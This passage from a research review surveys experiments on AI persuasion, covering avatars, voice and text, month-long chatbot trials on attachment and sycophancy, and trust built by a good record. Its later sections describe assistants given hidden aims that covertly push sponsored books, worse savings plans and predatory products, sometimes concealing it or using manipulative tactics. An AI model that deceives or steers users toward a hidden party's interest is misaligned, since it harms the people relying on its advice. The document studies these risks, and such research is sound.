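In a second experiment with 256 people, women were more willing to follow a male avatar (6.69) than a female one (6.37), while men showed no clear preference. This result seems to conflict with the phone study, but Benadof and colleagues used only one avatar of each gender, so women may have preferred that particular male avatar.

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori gave 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to have a mammogram or begin psychotherapy. The same text came from either a named human professional or a realistic avatar that the researchers labelled as AI. The women trusted the avatar less (5.08 out of 7, compared with 5.73 for the human) and considered its information slightly less accurate. Yet they were about as willing to act on the recommendation, with averages of 4.82 for the avatar and 4.72 for the human.

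The sample was large enough to make a big disadvantage for the avatar unlikely. The difference in intentions has a margin of error of about a third of a point, so the avatar's true disadvantage is probably no more than a quarter of a point. But the effect of the source differed significantly between mammography and psychotherapy, so the overall average could hide opposite effects in the two. Sartore and Signori also report that the avatar seemed eerier, but their table gives the human the higher eeriness score. They may have scored the scale in reverse, but the discrepancy makes the finding hard to rely on.

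Of the ten experiments in this table, only four tested speech or video against something people read:

| What people received | Participants | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI phone call, male or female voice | About 4,300, US | Views on defence spending and aid | No meaningful difference between voices |
| Live AI voice conversation, or recording one's own views | 616, UK | Opinion on feminism | AI moved people towards its position |
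| Live AI audio with transcript, or an unrelated conversation | 24 in the audio group, US | Agreement with a claim | Audio above control |
| Live future self in text, voice or avatar | 92 | Connection to one's future self | All above control, no significant difference between forms |
| Political video or transcript | 7,609, US | Belief in an event; attitudes | Video well ahead on belief, slightly ahead on attitudes |
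| AI video or text about foreign policy | Survey respondents | Emotions and policy preferences | Video equal to plain long text |
| Personalised avatar, personalised image or generic video | Over 21,000, India | Clicks on an advertisement | Avatar ahead of both |
| Avatar or its human original | 211, China | Intention to follow screening advice | Avatar lower |
| Realistic avatar, cartoon avatar or human | 650, US | Intention to follow dental advice | Realistic avatar equal, cartoon lower |
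| Labelled avatar or human professional | 338 women | Trust; intention to seek care | Avatar lower on trust, equal on intention |

### Why trust and behaviour can diverge

Trust ratings measure how people judge the messenger, but their decisions also depend on the advice itself. Sartore and Signori explain their result with dual-process theory, arguing that possible cancer matters enough for people to weigh the advice and pay less attention to who gives it. The subject of the advice did affect intentions much more than the source, with a difference of 1.39 points in favour of mammography over psychotherapy and only 0.10 between the avatar and the human. But the researchers did not measure how much was at stake for each woman or include a trivial subject for comparison. Many of the women may also have made up their minds about mammograms before the experiment.

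Some decisions also require more trust than others. When Benadof and colleagues told people that the realistic avatar was AI-generated, their willingness to follow the instructions was not significantly lower than with the human presenter, but their willingness to return to the same dentist was, by about 0.3 points. Patients can follow sensible instructions from a source they dislike and still choose another dentist. An insurance company might sell a policy through an avatar and then lose the customer at renewal. The scale may have hidden some of the effect on compliance, because average answers of 6.5 out of 7 leave little room for a better presenter to score higher.

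People can also enjoy a conversation that does not change their minds. Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy (excessive agreement or careful avoidance of any real challenge) in at least 87% of conversations in every condition. Users who encountered it felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and called it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more than other users' did. Participants also rated the two opposing AIs as similarly persuasive, although one of them shifted opinions more.

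Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that the AI's appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts in belief, both in their main text group and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to authority when its other arguments were failing. Still, they suggest that an assistant can sound credible without becoming more persuasive.

This implies that distrust gives users limited protection, since someone may find an avatar untrustworthy and still follow its advice. Users also cannot rely on their own sense of how persuasive a conversation was. A company that judges its assistant by satisfaction surveys could miss that the assistant substantially influences its customers' opinions.

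### Avatar quality, disclosure and novelty

Avatar quality accounts for some of the disagreement between the health studies. In the dental experiment, only the cartoon avatar made people less willing to follow the instructions, and viewers found its video less clear and less useful, even though the script was identical. Benadof and colleagues collected these data in December 2023, so realistic avatars could match a human presenter on a simple task by then. Today's avatars should do so more easily. But realism has its own risks. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which avatars with participants' own faces seemed more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces. They also cite work suggesting that a mismatch between a realistic face and its voice can undermine trust.

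An artificial-sounding voice can suit some messages. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which synthetic voices made climate change seem more threatening than human voices did, because listeners found them frightening, which increased their intention to protect the environment. In another study they cite, human narrators made audiobooks more credible and persuasive. Designers may therefore choose different voices depending on whether they want to alarm or reassure people.

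Sartore and Signori suggest that their avatar did better than the one in the cancer-screening study because it was clearly labelled as artificial. In their view, a label turns a vague unease into a fact that people can accept and move past. But the two studies also differed in country, disease and presentation, so comparing them does not show what effect the label had. The dental experiment assigned labels at random, and it gives the idea only partial support. With a label, the cartoon avatar's deficit in compliance shrank from 0.26 to 0.10 points, while the realistic avatar went from no deficit to one of 0.16. Neither change is large compared with its uncertainty. The difference may arise because viewers can already see that a cartoon is artificial, whereas a label on a realistic avatar may surprise them.

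Novelty could affect the results in either direction. Kumar and Kapoor warn that people may have clicked on the avatar advertisements because they had never seen one before, in which case the advantage would shrink as such advertisements become common. Unease about artificial doctors may also fade with familiarity, which would make avatars more effective over time. Every experiment in the table measured reactions to a single conversation or brief exposure, so they do not establish which change is larger. Albrecht and colleagues cite a longer trial in which the early benefits of a voice chatbot over text declined with prolonged use.

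## Trials of repeated contact over days and weeks

Researchers need to bring the same people back for repeated conversations to see whether they tire of an assistant, grow attached to it or start to take its advice more readily. Several groups have done this since 2025, for periods ranging from five days to about three months, mostly with text chatbots. They have learned a good deal about how people come to feel about an AI, but much less about how it can then influence what they believe or do.

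### Text and voice over four weeks

MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the main trial comparing text with voice over weeks. In it, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use, meaning habits that resemble addiction.

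*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) exists in two versions with different conclusions. In March 2025, it reported that voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. MIT Media Lab's summary, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, added that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. News coverage was simpler. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* led with the link between time spent and loneliness. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds study finds* put voice in the headline, drawing partly on OpenAI's separate analysis of data from its own platform.

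The later version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The earlier analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which can create a difference where none exists. The researchers assigned participants to voice or text, but participants chose how long to use it, and the medium may have influenced that choice. For example, perhaps only very lonely people would type to a chatbot for ten minutes a day, while mildly lonely people would also talk to one for that long. Among people who spent ten minutes, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even if voice had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned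 to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

The null result also carries some information. With about 327 people in each medium, the margin of error for comparing two of them is

1.96 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.15 SD,

or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. The trial would probably have detected a moderate effect of voice on loneliness or dependence but could have missed a small one. It was less precise about particular combinations, such as an engaging voice in personal conversations, because each of the nine groups had only about 109 people.

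Heavy use was correlated with loneliness but may not have caused it. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang made this point to reporters and also noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot. The trial therefore cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than four weeks without it. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, became more dependent, but this is also a correlation and does not show that trust or attraction caused the dependence.

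*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, describes the trial as a study of socialising, problematic use, dependence and loneliness. None of these four outcomes is a measure of persuasion. Someone who depends on an assistant may be easier to influence, but the researchers did not instruct the assistant to influence anyone.

### Relationship-seeking in measured doses

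Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used only text in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, but controlled the AI's manner much more precisely. Developers usually make a chatbot friendlier through written instructions, which give only rough control and which users can undo by asking for a different tone.

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained one further list of numbers, a steering vector. Adding it to the activations makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. They applied it at an intermediate layer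 of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose of steering. At 0 the model behaves normally. At 1 it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, gradually discloses more about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and its replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different tone, the steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points.

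For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the population on age, gender and race. Each participant chatted with one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In both studies, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

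The table compares "warm" models (doses above 0) with "cold" models (doses below 0) among people who had daily contact with them. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) | Steady |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
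| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Steady after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared before and after only |

The engagement gap closed because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold, formal ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the formal models more. Companies often use single conversations to collect user preferences for training. A developer who tests two personalities this way would overestimate how much people will enjoy the friendlier one a month later.

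Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Enjoyment of the warm models declined, yet people's sadness at the end of each week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the models. But the increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A reaction to losing the AI could produce this pattern even if no bond had been building steadily beforehand.

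The researchers also used a measure that did not rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the month-long study, 44% chose to say goodbye, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session study, and the warm models did not on average produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

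Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5, and people liked the model less at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine that professes too much feeling puts people off, as in the uncanny valley. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Ordinary products were therefore moving towards the dose with the strongest effects, perhaps without any company aiming for it.

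The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but participants may still have been responding partly to the AI's agreement with them.

The paper also classifies 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their liking for the AI fell over time while their sadness at the end of each week rose. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so very small changes count. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and sadness rose for about 68%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both, more than the 23% who did. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who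 also discussed emotional matters instead of policy, it was one more for every 11.

Using a warm model for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or wellbeing, but it made people 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. A single session had no significant effect on that belief. The change counts as persuasion under the broad definition used here, even though the conversations were not meant to influence the belief. Attachment may not explain the change, because the warm models' manner includes claims to have feelings and experiences, and participants had heard such claims for a month.

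### Memory and other personal information

Memory made almost no difference to the AI's appeal. Half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' daily trial used a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. Yet they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful. They saw it as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and said that AI seemed more conscious to them (4.5 points). People also rated warm models without memory 13 points more personalised than cold ones. An attentive manner may give much of the same impression as memory.

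*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested personalisation. The trial, by Google DeepMind researchers, checks an assumption in the DeepMind inventory that lists personalisation among six mechanisms of AI persuasion, which Akbulut had also worked on. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. One group's chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about each person's life, habits and personality, and the third's had no personal information.

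Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot by about 0.15 points a session, and found it more competent and more useful. Their self-reported likelihood of taking its advice also rose by 0.08 points a session, or about a third of a point between the first day and the fifth. This is the most direct sign in any of these trials that influence grows with contact, but it relies on self-reports and concerns advice that participants had been asked to seek. The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

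Personalisation did not increase closeness, and at first users in the personalised groups were less willing to take advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 lower in the questionnaire group than in the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest reactance, since a chatbot that already knows things about a new user may seem intrusive. That could explain the questionnaire group's result, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalise may have caused the difference. The questionnaire group caught up by about 0.05 points a session, which would leave it about 0.2 points behind on the fifth day.

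Two smaller findings suggest that memory increases the chatbot's influence. At the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some plausible and some impossible. People in the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones than people without personalisation did (0.17 SD), but no more of the impossible ones. The rate at which they disclosed personal details in their messages also grew faster, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The researchers did not correct these exploratory analyses for the number of comparisons, so both results could be due to chance. If the disclosure result is real, users may tell an assistant with memory more about themselves without realising it.

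These results are consistent with the text experiments in *Science*, where knowing a participant's opinions and demographic profile increased persuasion by less than half a point. But both trials used memory to make a chatbot attentive. Neither tested an AI that records which appeals have worked on a person and repeats them, which is the use Rosenberg worries about.

Repeated contact may also increase an AI's influence indirectly, by making other advisers less attractive. After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships.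 Someone who finds friends harder work than a chatbot may stop asking them for a second opinion, even if the chatbot's arguments are no more convincing than before.

### Trust earned by being right

People might also come to trust an assistant simply because its advice has been good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. The five encounters were in writing and took place within one session, so the experiments tested the effect of a track record but not of any attachment that might develop over weeks.

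Participants answered 30 questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant about a question the participant had been unsure of. It persuaded 95% of participants if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. People that unsure would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance, so even four errors in a row did not remove the adviser's influence.

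The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but did not tell them the correct answers. The later experiments added brief written hints and human advisers for comparison, and ended with a question on which participants had been confident. Jones and colleagues summarise the share of people persuaded as follows:

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
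| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a good record gave the adviser no advantage, and the researchers treat the two figures in the bottom row as equivalent. Participants apparently could not tell from the conversations alone that an adviser was consistently misleading them.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI, and that seeing mistakes lowers this trust more than seeing good advice raises it. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser's success rate in cases where it disagreed with the participant fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations. But the always-right adviser's rate rose from 80% to 95%, so a good record may also help if people can see it.

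A good record can also help a dishonest adviser. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been helpful argued for a false answer in its last conversation with each of 24 people, and it persuaded 96% of them. Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people more often than human ones did (83% compared with 65%), and having been right before increased their persuasiveness more.

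Users of everyday assistants can check some answers much sooner than others. They soon find out whether the assistant was right about a train time or a restaurant's opening hours. They learn whether it recommended a good insurance policy only if they make a claim, and most people never do. An assistant could therefore earn trust with answers that users can check, then use that trust to get them to accept recommendations that they can't. The experiments make this plausible but did not test it, because all five of their questions were of the same kind.

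### Opinions and requests over several encounters

Few trials have measured persuasion more than once in the same people. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who each had four written conversations, a week apart, with one of four language models. Each person kept the same model and the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how far it had changed their opinion, how firmly they held their original view and how human the AI seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

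Carrillo and colleagues built the collection so that other researchers could study how these answers change from week to week. Its design limits what those researchers can conclude about familiarity. Participants who return to the same model also return to the same subject, so a fourth conversation about climate change may have little effect because the AI has no new arguments left. Carrillo and colleagues also describe no comparison group that had no conversations. The collection includes only the 770 of 2,644 registrants who completed all four weeks, and those who disliked the AI may have been among the first to leave.

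The measure of opinion change is also weak. Participants estimated how much each conversation had changed their opinion, whereas most persuasion experiments ask for the opinion before and after. Such estimates can be misleading. In the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, people rated two AIs as about equally persuasive although one had shifted opinions more.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of romance scams, in which a fraudster builds an emotional bond before asking for money. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one a person and the other an AI, believing both to be human. Participants reported significantly more trust in the AI (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner.

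If those percentages refer to all 22 participants, about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. A difference of six people gives only a rough estimate of the effect, which also depends on how skilled the human partners were. The study is better evidence that an AI can match a person over a week of friendly messages than that it is more than twice as persuasive. The participants also did not know that one of their partners was an AI, whereas people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to one.

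Even here, people may have complied with the AI for reasons other than trust. Everything it wrote differed from what the human partner wrote, and any of those differences could have increased trust, compliance, or both.

### Attachment and persuasion in separate trials

Set side by side, the trials have few outcomes in common:

| Trial | Contact | Medium | Feelings about the AI | Influence on beliefs or actions |
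|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text and voice | Dependence, trust | Not an outcome |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text | Attachment, appeal | Beliefs about AI; other results to follow |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Text | Closeness | Advice taken, by self-report |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 weekly sessions | Text | Trust, humanness | Opinion change, by self-report |
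| Jones and colleagues | 5 conversations in one session | Text | Reliability, likeability | Answers to factual questions |
| Gressel and colleagues | 7 days | Text | Trust | Compliance with a request |
| Velez and colleagues | At least 12 weeks | Mostly text | Trust in the platform | Opinion on basic income |

The worry about companions and long-term assistants has two steps: the AI's behaviour makes people attached, and attachment makes them easier to influence. Put as a calculation,

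influence gained through attachment = effect of the AI's behaviour on attachment × effect of attachment on influence.

Kirk and colleagues estimated experimentally that warm models increase attachment by about 6 points on the measure of sadness. None of these trials experimentally measured how much attachment increases persuasion. If ten extra points of attachment made people shift their opinions by one point more, the warm models would gain 0.6 points of persuasion. If the effect of attachment were ten times as large, they would gain 6 points, which is more than half the average effect of a political conversation in the *Science* experiments.

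A correlation between attachment to a chatbot and following its suggestions cannot show how much attachment increases the chatbot's influence, because people who are generally enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to do both. Trust in a service also does not guarantee influence. In the eight-week field experiment, participants' trust had risen slightly before the covert arguments began, but the arguments still had almost no effect.

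Kirk and colleagues may already have much of the evidence. Every week, their participants also discussed with the AI moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. Because the researchers randomly assigned the level of relationship-seeking, they can test whether the warm models influenced these decisions more and whether the difference grew over the month. They have reserved those results for a separate paper.

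Even that paper will concern text. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different voices for four weeks but did not measure persuasion. Frantzi and colleagues measured persuasion by voice, but only in a single conversation of about ten minutes. None of the trials in the table gave the AI a face.

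## Tests of assistants with a hidden aim

In most of the trials that lasted days or weeks, the assistant had nothing to gain from what people decided. A commercial assistant may also serve an advertiser, a shop that pays commission or its provider's sales department. Several research groups have given an assistant an aim of this kind without telling the people who asked it for advice, and measured what those people chose.

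### Control over the options

Advertisers normally have to win over buyers who can see rival offers, but an assistant decides which offers its user sees. Suppose 30 insurers sell travel cover and the assistant shows the holidaymaker policies from three of them. If the assistant selects the three at random and the holidaymaker then picks one at random, the chance that a particular insurer makes the sale is

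chance of being shown × chance of being picked = 3/30 × 1/3 ≈ 3%.

If the assistant always includes the insurer that pays it a commission, the first factor rises to 1 and the chance of a sale rises to 33%, even if it describes all three policies fairly. If the holidaymaker lets the assistant buy whichever policy it recommends, the second factor can also rise to 1.

An assistant can also steer a user's choice by asking some questions and not others. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this tactic with a simulated shopping agent. For example, an insurance assistant might ask how much the user worries about a relative falling ill but never ask about the user's budget. The user could answer honestly and end up with an expensive policy that seems to match everything they said.

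Experiments with human participants have mostly tested a milder arrangement, in which the assistant recommends and the person still chooses.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the titles it showed as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

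One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The other four groups chatted with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which searched the catalogue and displayed its suggestions in a row. Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

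| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the rate, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it by a significant 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

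The labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so they may have reduced it by as much as 12 points or not at all. The labelled and concealed versions also came from a second study, run about three weeks after the first. This difference matters little for a gap of 20 points but adds some doubt about a gap of 6.

Concealment roughly halved the models' influence, from 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance to 21 points above it. The share of participants who reported any bias fell by only about a third, from 22% to 15%. A company that wanted immediate sales might therefore prefer open enthusiasm, which most participants did not recognise as promotion, while one that feared complaints might choose concealment and accept fewer sales.

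Salvi and colleagues used three other language models to label the tactics in every book description. The persuading models linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes more often than they did other books (a gap of 65 points). They undersold the alternatives by adding caveats more often (55 points) and describing them more flatly (42 points). Demonstrably false praise was rare. Adding caveats to the alternatives was the tactic most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, although this is only a correlation.

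Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others, but only 29 words longer when the models had to conceal their aim. Much of the steering therefore consisted of emphasis and omission, which are harder for users to check than false claims.

### What the buyers lost

After the task, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 in exchange for the book. In each group, between 30% and 39% of participants kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers infer that the models had convinced participants, because people who had only given in would have taken the money.

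The offer tested that only crudely. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar, so few can have wanted their choice very much. The software had also picked the sponsored titles at random from those that matched a request, so they were about as suitable as the rest and a persuaded reader had little to regret. With about 400 people in each group, the comparison could also have missed a difference of 6 points.

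The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search. Most of those who had kept their book therefore met the test of still endorsing a decision after learning how someone influenced it. The test doesn't cover the majority who had already taken the dollar.

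An experiment gives a clearer measure of harm when one option is objectively better. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes a study of 3,700 people who chose between two fictional savings plans. Both plans tracked the same stock index, but each was cheaper on one of two fees, which hid that one plan always cost less overall. Participants earned more if they chose the better plan.

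Without advice, 64% of participants picked the cheaper plan. The share rose to 87% when a chatbot recommended that plan, and fell to 34% when researchers had told the chatbot to recommend the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence. Financial knowledge gave only partial protection. People who invested larger sums tended to be more financially literate, and over 87% of them chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after the chatbot gave them misleading advice.

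### Hypothetical choices about money and feelings

In a smaller experiment, 233 people read scenarios about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the conflict with a friend, the good option was to deal with the problem constructively, and the harmful ones included self-blame and avoidance.

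Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version had instructions to serve the user. A manipulative version had a hidden target among the harmful options and a scoring system that rewarded it for steering participants toward it. A third version had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics. All three received the participant's personality scores.

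The researchers reported odds ratios for rating the hidden target above the good option. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's.

| Compared with the neutral version | Money | Emotional matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Hidden target and list of tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 |

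If 20% of people preferred the harmful target after talking with the neutral version, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that share to 57%, and 7.96 would raise it to 67%. For comparison, instructing the chatbot to persuade in the book experiment produced an odds ratio of 4.3 relative to the neutral chatbot.

The list of tactics gave no clear overall advantage, which suggests that a company with little expertise in psychology could build a manipulative assistant just by giving it a hidden aim. But the participants judged unbranded products and a fictional person's troubles, with nothing at stake. People may be less willing to follow bad advice about their own friend, or more willing if they are upset.

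### Efficacy and propensity

An assistant may try to manipulate people and fail, or influence them strongly without using any tactic an observer would call manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change, separately from propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. The researchers counted uses of eight such tactics, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and fear, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

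A team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a split of money between a safe and a risky fund, or a choice between two food supplements. Two versions of the model had the same covert goal, but one had instructions not to deceive and the other had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that were also slanted towards one side.

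The next table uses the paper's counts. The first three rows give the share who switched among people who initially disagreed with the side that the AI or the cards promoted. The last three give the share of all participants who then gave up or risked some of their bonus in line with their final view.

| | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides: cards | 35% | 31% | 46% |
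| Switched sides: AI with a covert goal | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Switched sides: AI told to manipulate | 65% | 49% | 55% |
| Committed money: cards | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Committed money: AI with a covert goal | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Committed money: AI told to manipulate | 62% | 15% | 11% |

The AI changed more minds than the cards did in finance and public policy, but it significantly increased financial commitments only in finance. People apparently changed their opinions about a policy more readily than they donated to support it.

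King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, says the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions. But the cards were also unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. When the model was instructed to manipulate, a larger share of people switched sides on supplements than on policy. The result is therefore poor evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health. The fictional supplements also concerned only sleep, digestion and inflammation.

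In the policy conversations, the only ones where the researchers measured propensity, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. This higher rate brought little extra influence. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, the model did significantly better with those instructions than without them in only three of twelve comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change.

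Training a model to stop using these tactics might therefore leave most of its influence intact. The counts are also uncertain because a language model made them. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

The risk also depends on how willing a model is to serve a party other than the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests of twelve models told to promote sponsored options. When GPT-4o brought up a sponsored alternative, it disclosed the sponsorship only 29% of the time. When the sponsor's product was predatory and the user was in financial distress, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 promoted it in all 200 trials, and ten open-source models did so in 958 of 1,000. Newer commercial models may refuse more often.

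DeepMind's evaluation covered only text. King names audio, video, images and agentic capabilities as the next subjects of its research.

### Persuasion without instructions

Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has given them an aim. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users, starting from questions people posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Without instructions to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts.

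These figures depend on a very broad definition, which counts encouraging someone who feels depressed. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of the models' replies. DeepMind used a narrower list and found manipulative tactics in just 1.9% of Gemini's replies, in simulated conversations where Gemini was instructed only to help the user decide.

Simulated users may also distort the results. DeepMind found manipulative tactics in 22.3% of replies to simulated users when the model had a covert goal, compared with 8.8% of replies to real people. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

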